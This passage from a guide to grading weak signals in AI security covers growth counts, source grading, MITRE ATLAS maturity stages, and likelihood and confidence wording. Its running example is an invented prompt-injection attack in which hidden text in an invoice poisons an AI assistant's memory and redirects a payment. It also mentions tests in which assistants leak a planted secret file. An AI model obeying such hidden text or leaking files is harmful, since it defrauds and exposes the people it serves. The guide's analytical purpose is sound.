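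Dividing a count of papers by the total number, N, doesn't correct for changes in what the papers contain. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month because AI had made papers much easier to produce and its moderators were seeing more thin ones. *Times Higher Education* reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 that month. Thirty-six papers in 2026 may therefore contain less new evidence than 36 papers would have in 2020, and the new limit complicates comparisons between September and October.

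Javier, Masimore and colleagues (2022), in *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics*, measured the general growth directly. They sorted about 14 million publications, patents and grants from 2014 to 2018 into 10,000 topics and fitted a curve of steady percentage growth to each:

N = N₀ × e^(kt), so annual growth in % = 100 × (e^k − 1)

The average topic grew by 3.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so a topic growing by 3% was slightly below average. Fitting the curve to all five years also gives a margin of error, which comparing only the first and last years cannot. Growth was fastest for blockchain, at 106% a year, plus or minus 25 points.

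Zhou and colleagues took two further precautions when they built their reference list of early signals in AI. They left out survey papers, because one survey mentions dozens of topics and inflates the count for each. For the final year, they counted papers that cited the early work instead of papers that used the same words, since researchers often rename an idea as it matures. Two experts still had to examine the 125 candidates that passed all the numerical tests, and the final list had 66.

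### How well the counts work

Researchers have often judged these methods by whether the results look sensible. In the hypersonics study, specialists checked 442 terms, and Ebadi and colleagues then looked at which weak signals had become strong in a later period. These included "aeroshell", "magnetohydrodynamics" and "microstructures", all connected with real advances, but also "ice", "echo" and "tangential". The method missed "glider" until the last period, 2009 to 2020, although boost-glide missiles had been in development since the early 2000s. Analysts also can't work out from a list of signals that rose how many others faded.

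Single words are hard to interpret, so *WISDOM* (Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier, 2024) uses topics instead. Its software grouped 9,046 papers on underwater sensing, published from 2004 to 2021, into 73 topics, and the team tracked each topic's share over three six-year periods. Eighteen topics were weak signals in at least one period, but none became a strong signal in the next. Ebadi and colleagues cited published work showing interest in some of them, such as fish tracking, and left tracking their later development to future research.

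Some of the labels in WISDOM are based on little evidence. One of the five strong signals was a topic with only 12 papers in 18 years. Another topic, labelled "China's Military Modernization", had "chick", "parent" and "young" as its top words for 2015, so the software had probably mixed in papers about birds. An analyst should read a few of the documents behind any signal before repeating its label.

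Javier and colleagues list bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic, among their 200 fastest-growing topics, and say that an analyst would have to find out why it was growing. In their view, the method narrows down what experts should examine but does not determine which topics are emerging.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody had agreed on what a right answer would be. Boutaleb, Picault and Grosjean (2024), in *BERTrend*, another program for finding weak signals, noted that the field had no widely accepted test data or measure for comparing methods. Two tests from 2026 try to fill this gap, and simple counting does poorly on both.

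In *C-Unseen*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2026) tested Yoon's method and their own on the edit history of OpenAI's Wikipedia page. They marked five major events, such as the dismissal and return of its chief executive in 2023, and the earlier facts that had pointed to them. Yoon's method raised 311 alerts. About ten matched an earlier fact, and these covered three of the five events, even though a single shared word was enough for a match. Lairgi and colleagues' method, in which a language model looks for facts that conflict with the general picture, covered all five, and 44% of its alerts were correct. The test was small and covered only one company, and they added 16 of the 773 facts by hand.

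Gracia (2026) ran a larger test on the medical literature in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*. A method had to name 20 topics for each year from 2017 to 2022, for 120 choices in all. A choice was a success if the topic's number of papers per year tripled within three years and reached 100, and a failure if it fell by at least 30%.

| Method | Successes out of 120 | Failures out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
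| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Largest topics | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest-growing topics | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection, which looks for sudden rises in activity | 45 | 10 |

Fast growth is a useful clue, because choosing topics by it found about twelve times as many successes as choosing at random. But the fastest-growing topics were also more than twice as likely to shrink as to triple. An analyst who sees memory poisoning grow by 34% a year has learned that researchers are interested now, and should not assume that growth will continue at the same rate. Gracia also checked 125 drug molecules, of which 16 had failed, and found that early signal strength separated the successes from the failures no better than chance.

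Word counts can also mislead because words change meaning. Gracia's data linked the abbreviation "SOF" to the hepatitis drug sofosbuvir. In reproductive biology it had long meant a fluid for growing embryos, and at the date Gracia examined, 26 of 34 supposed papers on the drug were about something else. "Jailbreak", now a term in AI security, once referred mainly to phones. Reading the oldest hits for a term is a quick way to find such mistakes.

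The more serious limitation is that both of Yoon's measures count text. Diffusion is meant to represent Hiltunen's "issue" dimension, but a burst of news coverage would raise it even if no new test or theft had occurred.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long rated how well their reports are supported. British naval intelligence developed one method, the Admiralty code, around the start of the Second World War, and NATO adopted a version of it. The analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

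| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number depends on the report's content and whether independent sources support it. For example, a false rumour from a good source is graded B5, and a report from a known liar that others confirm is graded E1. F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, which is common with weak signals. They do not rank below E and 5.

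In the 1960s, American army researchers found that people using the code mostly gave matching grades, such as B2 or C3, as if the letter and number were a single scale. In 1975, the psychologist Michael Samet found that army officers disagreed widely about what the grades meant. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel reviewed such methods in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (2019) and argued that these methods hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They proposed that analysts state a numerical probability that the information is accurate and revise it as more information comes in.

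The number scale also mixes confirmation with believability. A 1 requires confirmation, while grades 2 to 5 rate how believable the report is, so a true report from a lone witness can never earn a 1. A worse problem for weak signals is that NATO's definitions give low grades to information that conflicts with what analysts already believe. That is sensible for a report of a tank somewhere no tank could be. But an early finding is often valuable because it conflicts with existing beliefs, and a strict user of the code would mark it down for being new, as Ansoff's mentality filter describes.

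It is still worth grading the source separately from the content. An analyst can give each its own column, write a reason next to each grade, and avoid marking a finding down just because it is surprising.

### Grading a research paper

The rating code was made for reports whose origin the reader often can't inspect. A research paper describes its method and sometimes includes its software, so analysts can judge much more from its content. The source letter should reflect the research group's record, such as whether vendors confirmed the flaws it reported earlier. The university's fame is a poor substitute for that record. A new group with no record gets an F, which means its reliability can't be judged.

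Replication matters most for the number, and there are several kinds. Rerunning the invoice group's code on the same product can show that the group reported its result correctly. Rebuilding the attack from its description can rule out a bug in that code. Only testing other assistants can show that the problem extends beyond one product. Readers can't tell which of these was done if an entry is marked only "replicated".

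The analyst should then look at how realistic the test was. It matters whether the researchers attacked the product as a company would install it or a copy they had built themselves, and whether they had switched off the step in which a person approves a payment. A paper may report a success rate of 80% when the assistant reads a single invoice, but the rate may be far lower when it reads two hundred in a day. Even when a realistic test shows that an attack works, criminals may not be using it.

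It is easy to overlook how much access an attack requires. Anybody can carry out the invoice attack by sending the company a document. An attack that changes the model's internal settings requires an insider or a break-in first. Both results may be equally solid, but far fewer people could carry out the second attack.

Finally, the authors may gain from the result. A security firm that sells protection for assistants benefits if the attack looks frightening, and the assistant's vendor benefits if it looks contrived. Neither is necessarily wrong, but these interests are a reason to ask what an outsider can check. Gracia, for example, tested public methods and also a detector owned by Gracia's own company, which reportedly had 85 successes and 3 failures. The detector first narrows the field to promising candidates, and random choices among those would have produced 26.7 successes and 15.1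 failures. The result is impressive, but the company keeps the design secret for commercial reasons, and Gracia already knew the outcomes when developing the detector.

Gracia discloses all this and has sealed six lists of predictions with digital fingerprints so nobody can alter them before they come due in 2029 and 2030. Until then, a careful analyst might grade the 85 successes as 3 ("possibly true"). The results for the public methods deserve a better grade, because anyone could rerun those methods and the company has no product to promote with them.

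### MITRE's maturity stages

Evidence that an attack works is different from evidence that anyone uses it. The American non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and has labelled the techniques by maturity since September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three maturity stages according to the evidence for a technique's use.

| Label | Evidence | What would qualify for the invoice attack |
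|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique works in a research or academic setting | Hidden text changes the memory of an assistant that the researchers built |
| Demonstrated | It works in a demonstration on a realistic AI system, or in an exercise where a friendly team plays the attacker | Researchers redirect a test payment in a real product |
| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident | A thief redirects a real payment |

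The labels are still in use. MITRE (2026) used them in its February report on OpenClaw, an AI agent. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced a filter that sorts the catalogue by maturity. ATLAS now has a new release every month, so an analyst who copies a label should also record the date.

MITRE's catalogue has no label for an attack that someone has only argued to be possible, so a scanning team will need to add one. The catalogue covers attacks on AI systems, so the team will also have to assign the stage itself for crimes that use AI as a tool, such as voice-cloning fraud.

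A label applies to a technique, not to a single finding. The invoice attack would fall under "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", which MITRE added in the same update as the labels. If a thief poisoned another product's memory, the technique would count as realized even if nobody had yet stolen anything with an invoice. In its OpenClaw report, MITRE found seven techniques unique to that agent, but called all the techniques fairly mature because people had demonstrated or used them elsewhere. The register should therefore have one entry for the technique and another for the specific attack.

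A "realized" rating also requires only one incident. It doesn't show how many thefts have occurred or whether the vendor has since fixed the flaw.

### Counting one experiment twice

A second report makes a finding more believable only if it adds evidence of its own. Analysts can calculate the effect with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report would be if the finding were true than if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds that the finding is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

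Suppose an analyst initially gives a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that the invoice attack works on most assistants. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One report | 3 to 19 | about 14% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 19 | about 32% |
| Two reports of one experiment | 3 to 19 | about 14% |

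In the last row, the second report has a ratio of 1 because a journalist summarising the paper would write the same article whether or not the attack works on other assistants. The article is therefore not evidence either way. The error from counting such articles as independent evidence grows quickly with each one, and an analyst who did this with five articles about one experiment would raise their estimate from 5% to 93%.

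Many cases lie in between. A second group that uses the first group's code on another product may repeat a hidden mistake, but it still learns something new. The analyst might give its report a ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability to about 19%. The ratio is a judgement, but stating it at least lets a colleague dispute it.

To find such overlaps, the analyst should trace every report back to the test or incident behind it and check whether the reports share data, code, a product or an informant. An incident database and a security firm's threat report may both come from the same news story. Gracia points out that measures of spread can also count one event several times, if the event produces several new terms and a program treats each term as a new topic.

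Lairgi and colleagues give an example of real support. On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses without announcing it, and a single outlet reported the change. Six days after the removal, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This confirmation strengthened the signal more than any number of articles repeating the first story would have, because it added a new fact from a source in a position to know. A defence contract reportedly worth $200 million followed in June 2025.

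### A rating sheet

The sheet below rates the invoice finding without adding anything up. The details are invented.

| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 36 of 40,363 new arXiv papers mention memory poisoning; share up 34% a year | No growth as a share of AI security papers |
| Source reliability | B | The vendor confirmed two flaws that the group reported earlier |
| Information credibility | 3 | Code released, but no outside group has repeated the test |
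| Independent tests | 1 | All news stories go back to the same paper |
| Realism | Fairly high | Real product with its usual settings, but few invoices |
| Access needed | Low | The attacker only has to send an invoice |
| Authors' interests | None known | University funding, nothing to sell |
| Maturity stage | Demonstrated | No known criminal use of this attack |
| Potential impact, rated separately | Up to $50,000 per payment | The company's current limit for the assistant |

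The register still needs a short entry for strength, and the team should define each rating in advance. For example, "low" could mean a single test, "moderate" could mean independent tests on at least two products or one confirmed incident, and "high" could mean repeated confirmed use by criminals. Under these definitions, the invoice attack is low, regardless of press coverage or the amount of money at stake. If a second group succeeded on four other assistants with its own code, the team would raise the number of independent tests to two, the credibility grade to 1 and the strength to moderate. The maturity stage would remain "demonstrated" until somebody used the attack to steal.

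## Stating likelihood and confidence

The rating sheet covers the evidence for the invoice attack, but the security officer also wants to know whether anyone will steal money this way. Analysts usually answer such questions with phrases like "unlikely" or "a serious possibility", which readers often take to mean different odds than the analyst intended.

### Words that readers interpret differently

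The best-known example of people interpreting the same likelihood phrase differently comes from Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Kent sat on the board that approved American intelligence estimates in the 1950s. In March 1951, the board issued an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year, and called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

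The invasion never happened, but that doesn't show whose odds were most accurate, because events correctly given a 65% chance still fail to happen about one time in three.

Kent and a colleague then tried to assign numbers to words. They began with 11 phrases and gave each different odds, but found these distinctions too fine for their evidence. For their second table, they started with the numbers and used five levels. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, with margins of 5 to 12 percentage points either way.

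Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, resisted. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating them, and they pointed out that many readers are poets too and would miss a precise meaning anyway. Kent admitted this was true. The same year, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

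The word "could" causes the same trouble. "Criminals could use hidden text to redirect payments" is true whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

### Two official yardsticks

British and American intelligence agencies now have official tables of this kind. The British table, called the probability yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The National Cyber Security Centre uses the same yardstick in its forecasts. The American table is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

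| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
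| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Unlikely" covers about 25% to 35% in the British table and 20% to 45% in the American one. A 42% chance of a theft is therefore a "realistic possibility" in the British table but "unlikely" in the American one. Analysts who use these words in a register should name the table they follow.

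The British ranges also have gaps between them, so an analyst has to round an estimate of 22% up or down and has no term for exactly 50%. The American ranges meet at their edges, so 20% can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely".

PHIA prefers words because a figure such as 55% can look too precise when the judgement behind it isn't based on quantitative data. But an analyst has to think of a rough number to choose the right word. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) ask in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* why analysts don't just report that number. They suggest rounding most estimates to the nearest five percentage points and using finer steps for small probabilities. Finer steps matter for AI security because "remote" can mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and a company would prepare very differently for the two if the attack could ruin it.

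Analysts have seldom followed this advice. Of 379 declassified US national estimates from 1964 to 1994, Friedman and Zeckhauser found only 16 that expressed any probability in numbers. Having a table doesn't guarantee that analysts will use it. In The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's scale. The article proposes four categories instead of seven. Analysts might find that easier, but each word would cover a wider range, so readers would learn less from it. Adding a number, as in "unlikely (about 30%)", gives readers a more specific estimate with either table.

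### The UK's confidence ratings

Readers can't tell from a probability alone what the analyst based it on, so PHIA has analysts add an Analytical Confidence Rating of high, moderate or low to show how sound and stable that basis is. Analysts choose the rating by assessing three things, which are shown here for the 30% estimate of a theft by the invoice method.

| Category | What the analyst considers | The invoice estimate (invented) |
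|---|---|---|
| Information base | The information and sources behind the estimate | One paper about one product, and no count of comparable thefts |
| Analytical rigour | How the analyst examined that information | Five experts gave separate estimates, discussed them and revised them |
| Complexity and volatility | How the subject itself affects the estimate, for example how fast it is changing | One software update could stop the attack, and criminals' plans are unknown |

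The panel did careful work, but the other two categories are poor, so the rating is low. PHIA's analysts use an evaluation tool to reach the rating, and the published guidance gives no formula for weighing one category against another. They must also write a short statement explaining the source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how they could increase their confidence. This statement is more useful to the security officer than the rating because it can show what to do next. For example, if confidence is low because nobody has asked insurers about claims, the officer can call them.

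Confidence in a forecast can be low even when a signal is strong. For example, ten successful tests of the invoice attack would not show whether criminals will use it. Analytic confidence is also distinct from what psychologists call overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an article on overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, describes overconfident people as consistently assigning too much certainty to their judgements. An analyst can do that while openly admitting that the evidence is thin.

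### The climate panel's evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how report writers rate confidence in a finding. They judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two judgements they can derive a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement both tend to raise confidence, but no fixed rule converts a pair of judgements into a level.

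The scheme has its own table of likelihood words, with overlapping ranges. "Very likely" means 90% to 100%, "likely" 66% to 100%, "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%, and "unlikely" 0% to 33%. The scheme differs most from the British practice in when writers may use these words. They should give a likelihood for an event only if their confidence is high or very high. If a matter is ambiguous or poorly understood, they should report the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. They should never use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

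Under these rules, an analyst could not publish the 30% estimate for the invoice attack, because confidence in it is low. The analyst would write only "limited evidence", and could not rate agreement because there is only one paper. This caution suits a panel that summarises thousands of studies every few years, but a scanning team that followed the same rules would give no probability for most of its findings.

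The scheme works better for technical claims. Suppose 20 groups have tested whether hidden text can change an assistant's memory, and nearly all have succeeded. An analyst could report robust evidence, high agreement and high confidence. If the same groups disagreed about whether filters stop the attack, the analyst would rate that claim "robust evidence, low agreement". The analyst can state the chance of a theft separately, with its own confidence rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly advise writers to rate a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another.

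Even the IPCC's own writers apply the scheme unevenly. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed contributors to the panel's reports. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance, compared with about half of social scientists and engineers. Contributors' confidence rose more with evidence than with agreement. When the two conflicted, as with robust evidence and low agreement, 14% would not assign any confidence level. Some contributors to an earlier report had told another researcher that they regarded confidence and likelihood as interchangeable. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later reports, found that contributors were still increasing their use of confidence terms, although critics had complained that the difference between the scales was unclear.

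### Three statements compared

In these invented statements from a company's signal register, likelihood and confidence vary separately. The words follow the British yardstick.

| Statement | Likelihood | Confidence | Reason for the confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 31, 2027, a company, court or national cyber agency will publicly confirm a theft by the invoice method | Unlikely (about 30%) | Low | One paper, no count of comparable thefts, and a fix that could come at any time |
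| In next month's security test, a randomly chosen AI assistant will send out a planted secret file | Unlikely (about 30%) | High | This happened in 60 of the last 200 tests, and neither the assistants nor the test has changed |
| A search of last year's mail would find a document with hidden instructions for an AI assistant | Almost certain (about 95%) | Low | The estimate rests on a belief that attackers try everything, and nobody has looked |

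The theft and the leaked file have the same probability, but the officer should treat them differently. More research could change the theft estimate considerably, so it may be worth paying for, along with a cheap precaution in the meantime. Another month of testing would hardly change the estimate for the leaked file, so the officer should spend the money on fixing the assistants. Someone can settle the question about the mail by searching it this week.

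If a register rated the theft and the leaked file only as "unlikely", readers couldn't see the difference between them. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar point about a 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, in which US analysts judged Iran "unlikely" to be able to make enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. That wording would fit a 10% chance or a 40% chance, with either high or low confidence. The analysts carefully defined likelihood and confidence at the front of the estimate, but in the main judgements they used the word "confidence" 19 times to express probability and never gave both ratings for one judgement.

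### The case against confidence levels

The strongest criticism of these ratings comes from inside the American intelligence agencies. Researchers at the National Intelligence University urged the agencies to seriously consider refining or replacing their confidence levels. Their paper uses information up to April 2019, and ODNI (2024) released it after a freedom of information request.

The researchers first complained that a 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state their confidence without defining high, moderate or low. Agencies therefore set their own criteria. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of sources, but some also considered how many assumptions an analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be planting false information. "Moderate" could therefore mean different things in reports from different agencies. The researchers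 also saw an apparent drift to "moderate" in most reports, and a rating that rarely varies gives readers little information.

Their more basic objection was that likelihood and confidence depend on the same factors. Good evidence makes an analyst surer that something will happen and also surer of the estimate. In their example with imaginary countries, an analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow". But they considered it nonsensical to say with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow", since an analyst with so little evidence should not be almost certain.

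Senior officials had also complained that seeing a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence was confusing. Since 2015, the directive has told analysts to put them in separate sentences, but the university's researchers found that the confusion continued. They offered four options: write better guidance, rebuild the ratings on a firmer basis, replace them, or do nothing. They did not choose among them and asked readers for their views.

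The British ratings address part of this criticism, because PHIA names the three categories that analysts must assess and requires a statement of reasons. Analysts can still drift toward "moderate", however. A scanning team could check for this by counting its ratings once a year. If four out of five are "moderate", the team needs sharper definitions.

### How far new information could move the estimate

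A reply to the university's basic objection already existed. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that "confidence" has three meanings, which agencies have squeezed into one rating:

- *Reliability of the available evidence* is how far the estimate rests on facts about the case, as opposed to what the analyst already believed.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ about the right probability.
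- *Responsiveness to new information* is how far the estimate might move if the analyst kept working, given the time and money available.

Responsiveness is the most useful of these for somebody deciding whether to act now or wait. Two estimates can give the same likelihood but differ in responsiveness. The 30% estimate for the leaked file came from 60 leaks in 200 tests, so five more leaks in a row would raise it to 32% (65 in 205). If the company had seen three leaks in only ten tests, the estimate would also have been 30%, but five more leaks would have raised it to 53% (8 in 15).

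Friedman and Zeckhauser describe how this affected the search for Osama bin Laden. In the autumn of 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked them to find out more. By the following spring, they had run out of practical ways to do so. CIA officials still disagreed about how likely it was that bin Laden was there, with the head of the agency's bin Laden team putting it at 95% and the deputy director at 60%. But waiting was no longer likely to produce better information, and Obama ordered the raid.

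Another of their cases is a direct counterexample to the university's "nonsensical" example. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden was virtually certain that it was part of a weapons programme, but analysts could not find the programme's other parts, so he told Bush, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush decided not to bomb the site, and Israel destroyed it later that year. Both ratings mattered because Bush's policy on pre-emptive attacks required better evidence than a strong belief.

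The university's researchers are nearly right, though, if low confidence means only that the estimate might move a long way. An analyst's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, because otherwise they should change it now. An analyst at 95% can therefore expect no more than a 10% chance of falling to 50% or lower (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%), while one at 30% might have an even chance of moving to 60% or to zero. So "almost certain, with low confidence" makes sense as a comment on thin evidence, as in Hayden's briefing, but much less sense as a warning that the analyst expects to change their mind.

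Defining confidence by responsiveness alone also has a weakness. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of estimating the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate is largely speculation, but further study is unlikely to change it much, so confidence would be high by this definition. A reader who saw that rating might think the analyst had excellent evidence.

The safest approach is to state in numbers how far an estimate could move, and to explain the evidence and the disagreement in words. For the theft estimate, an analyst might write that three months of ordinary monitoring could move it to between 10% and 55%. This range is harder to misread than a confidence rating of "low", and colleagues can check after three months whether the estimate stayed within it.

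Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can tell the three meanings apart. They gave 223 officials at the US National War College three short scenarios, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in the building. They also varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, how much the analysts disagreed, and whether more work could change the estimate (responsiveness). Each factor affected the officials' answers. Responsiveness had its largest effect on their willingness to wait, about twice its effect on any other answer. When the analysts agreed, support for waiting averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale if more work could change the estimate, and 4.3 if it could not.

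In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated their own confidence in all three senses. They gave the same rating for all three only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways. The experiments suggest that a security officer could understand an entry that separately describes the evidence, the disagreement and how much the estimate could change. They were surveys with short, tidy texts, so they do not show that officials would make better decisions in a crisis.

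### How readers understand the words

The best evidence on the likelihood words comes from Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They first tested how members of the public in Britain and Australia read eight sentences from a climate panel's report. Only 27% of British and 25% of Australian best guesses fell within the official range, even though participants could consult the panel's table of words and ranges as they read. People read the extreme terms as much milder than the panel intended.

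Ho and colleagues then built vocabularies from how people use the words. In their better method, they worked out how well each probability fitted each phrase, and set the boundary between two neighbouring phrases at the point where the higher one began to fit better. Using answers from an American sample, they put "very unlikely" at 0 to 15%, "unlikely" at 15% to 40%, "likely" at 40% to 75% and "very likely" at 75% to 100%. Half of the British guesses and 45% of the Australian ones fell within these ranges.

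They repeated the exercise with professionals, using 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to build the vocabulary and 27 British ones to test it.

| Vocabulary | Share of British analysts' judgements within its ranges |
|---|---|
| Built from Canadian analysts' usage | 79% |
| UK Defence Intelligence, as used at the time | 56% |
| US National Intelligence Council | 53% |

The British analysts' interpretations of most phrases were closer to the American definitions than to the British ones. Their best estimates for "remote chance" averaged about 17%, although the American table puts "remote" at 5% or less.

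These results somewhat overstate the advantage of the new vocabularies. Many of their ranges are wider than the official ones, and a guess is more likely to fall in a wider range. The sample of analysts was also small. Ho and colleagues tested an older British vocabulary, which put "unlikely" at 15% to 20%, whereas PHIA now puts it at about 25% to 35%. The British analysts' average for the word was 28%, so the current range fits their usage better. Comparing old and new British reports therefore requires knowing which table each one used.

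A table of likelihood terms at the back of a report won't help much if readers misunderstand the terms even with a table in front of them. Ho and colleagues recommend printing the number or range beside the term each time it appears. Some miscommunication would remain, because people also interpret probabilities to fit what they already believe.

Officials have often resisted numbers for fear that precision would bias analysts or decision-makers, although *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) notes that researchers had rarely tested this. Readers may like numbers more than officials expect. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a trial in January 1976 in which analysts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency added a percentage to their judgements and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and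 128 (17%) replied. Most liked the percentages and few cared for the letters, so the agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters. With so few replies, the survey may mainly reflect the views of keen readers, and it did not test how well they understood the ratings. Still, a letter on its own, like the word "moderate" on its own, gives readers no reason for the level of confidence.

Confidence ratings can also change how people interpret likelihood terms. Kause and colleagues showed contributors to the climate reports the same likelihood terms with different confidence levels, and the contributors gave wider probability ranges for terms marked "medium confidence" than for those marked "high confidence". This is reasonable, but the official table gives one fixed range for each term, so readers have to guess how much to widen it. An analyst who wants readers to think of 20% to 45% should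 print that range.

### Whether to give weak signals probabilities

Some foresight practitioners would not put a number on the invoice finding. Ansoff's staged responses, for example, don't require one, because a firm can cap payments without knowing the odds of a theft. These practitioners look for signals to widen people's view of what might happen. A manager who sees "30%" may stop considering other possible futures, and a figure as low as 5% may lead a manager to ignore the rest of the report. These practitioners also doubt that the number means anything. Nobody has a base rate for an attack that one group has demonstrated once, so the figure may be a guess that readers mistake for a measurement.

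In Kent's scheme, an analyst calls an important event "possible", with no modifier, when the evidence can't support an estimate of its odds. The word is meant to alert readers to plan for the event. The climate panel's rule against rating ambiguous matters has a similar purpose.

But if the analyst gives no number, the officer still has to estimate the likelihood, and with less knowledge. Suppose that having a person approve every change of bank details costs the company $2,500 a year in staff time and would prevent a loss of $50,000. The approvals are worth paying for if the chance of such a loss in a year is above 5%. (The 5% applies to this one company, so it is not comparable with the 30% chance that somebody, somewhere, confirms a theft.) An officer who decides against the approvals is acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if nobody has written down an estimate.

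The objection is also somewhat weaker because the probability is for the event, not the signal. Everyone will eventually know whether anyone confirmed a theft by the end of 2027. A team that never estimates the probability of such events can't find out how good its judgement is.

Nor do probabilities have to narrow people's view. A 1990 US estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union set out four scenarios for the coming year, each with a short explanation and a rough probability. None got more space than the others, so readers could worry most about an unlikely scenario if it would do the most damage. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend this format, although it was the only one of their 379 estimates to give numbers for more than two outcomes. An invented version for the invoice attack might look like this:

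| By December 31, 2027 | Rough probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody publicly confirms a theft by this method | 30% |
| No confirmed theft, and the main vendors have closed the gap | 45% |
| No confirmed theft, and the gap is still open | 25% |

The last row, which a single figure of 30% would have hidden, may be the most worrying because it includes thefts that victims have kept quiet.

Practitioners who decline to give an estimate are sometimes right. If a panel's estimates still range from 2% to 90% after a full discussion, a median would suggest knowledge that the panel doesn't have. The analyst should write "possible", report the range, and say what evidence would make an estimate worthwhile. Kent warned that this works only if done rarely, because readers who see many "possibles" stop noticing them.

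### A model statement

PHIA (2025), in its *Common Analytical Standards*, asks for judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. A single sentence can hold all three, with the number beside the word. The American rule puts confidence in a separate sentence, which also leaves room for the reasons. Because people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise giving both sides of a probability. For the invoice attack, the full statement could read:

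> A company, court or national cyber agency is unlikely (about 30%) to publicly confirm, by December 31, 2027, a theft in which hidden text in a document made an AI assistant change a payment. Confidence in this estimate is low, and three months of ordinary monitoring could move the probability to anywhere between 10% and 55%.

The reasons should follow directly, so that a reader can challenge each one:

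- *Evidence:* One university group made the attack work on one product. Nobody has reported a criminal using it.
- *Source of the number:* There is no count of comparable thefts. The 30% is the median of five experts' best guesses, which ran from 20% to 45%.
- *Main assumption:* Vendors will go on letting assistants change payment details without a person's approval. If they stop, the estimate falls to about 10%.
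- *What would raise it:* A company reports a real attempt that its staff caught in time, or insurers begin to ask about AI assistants in claims forms.
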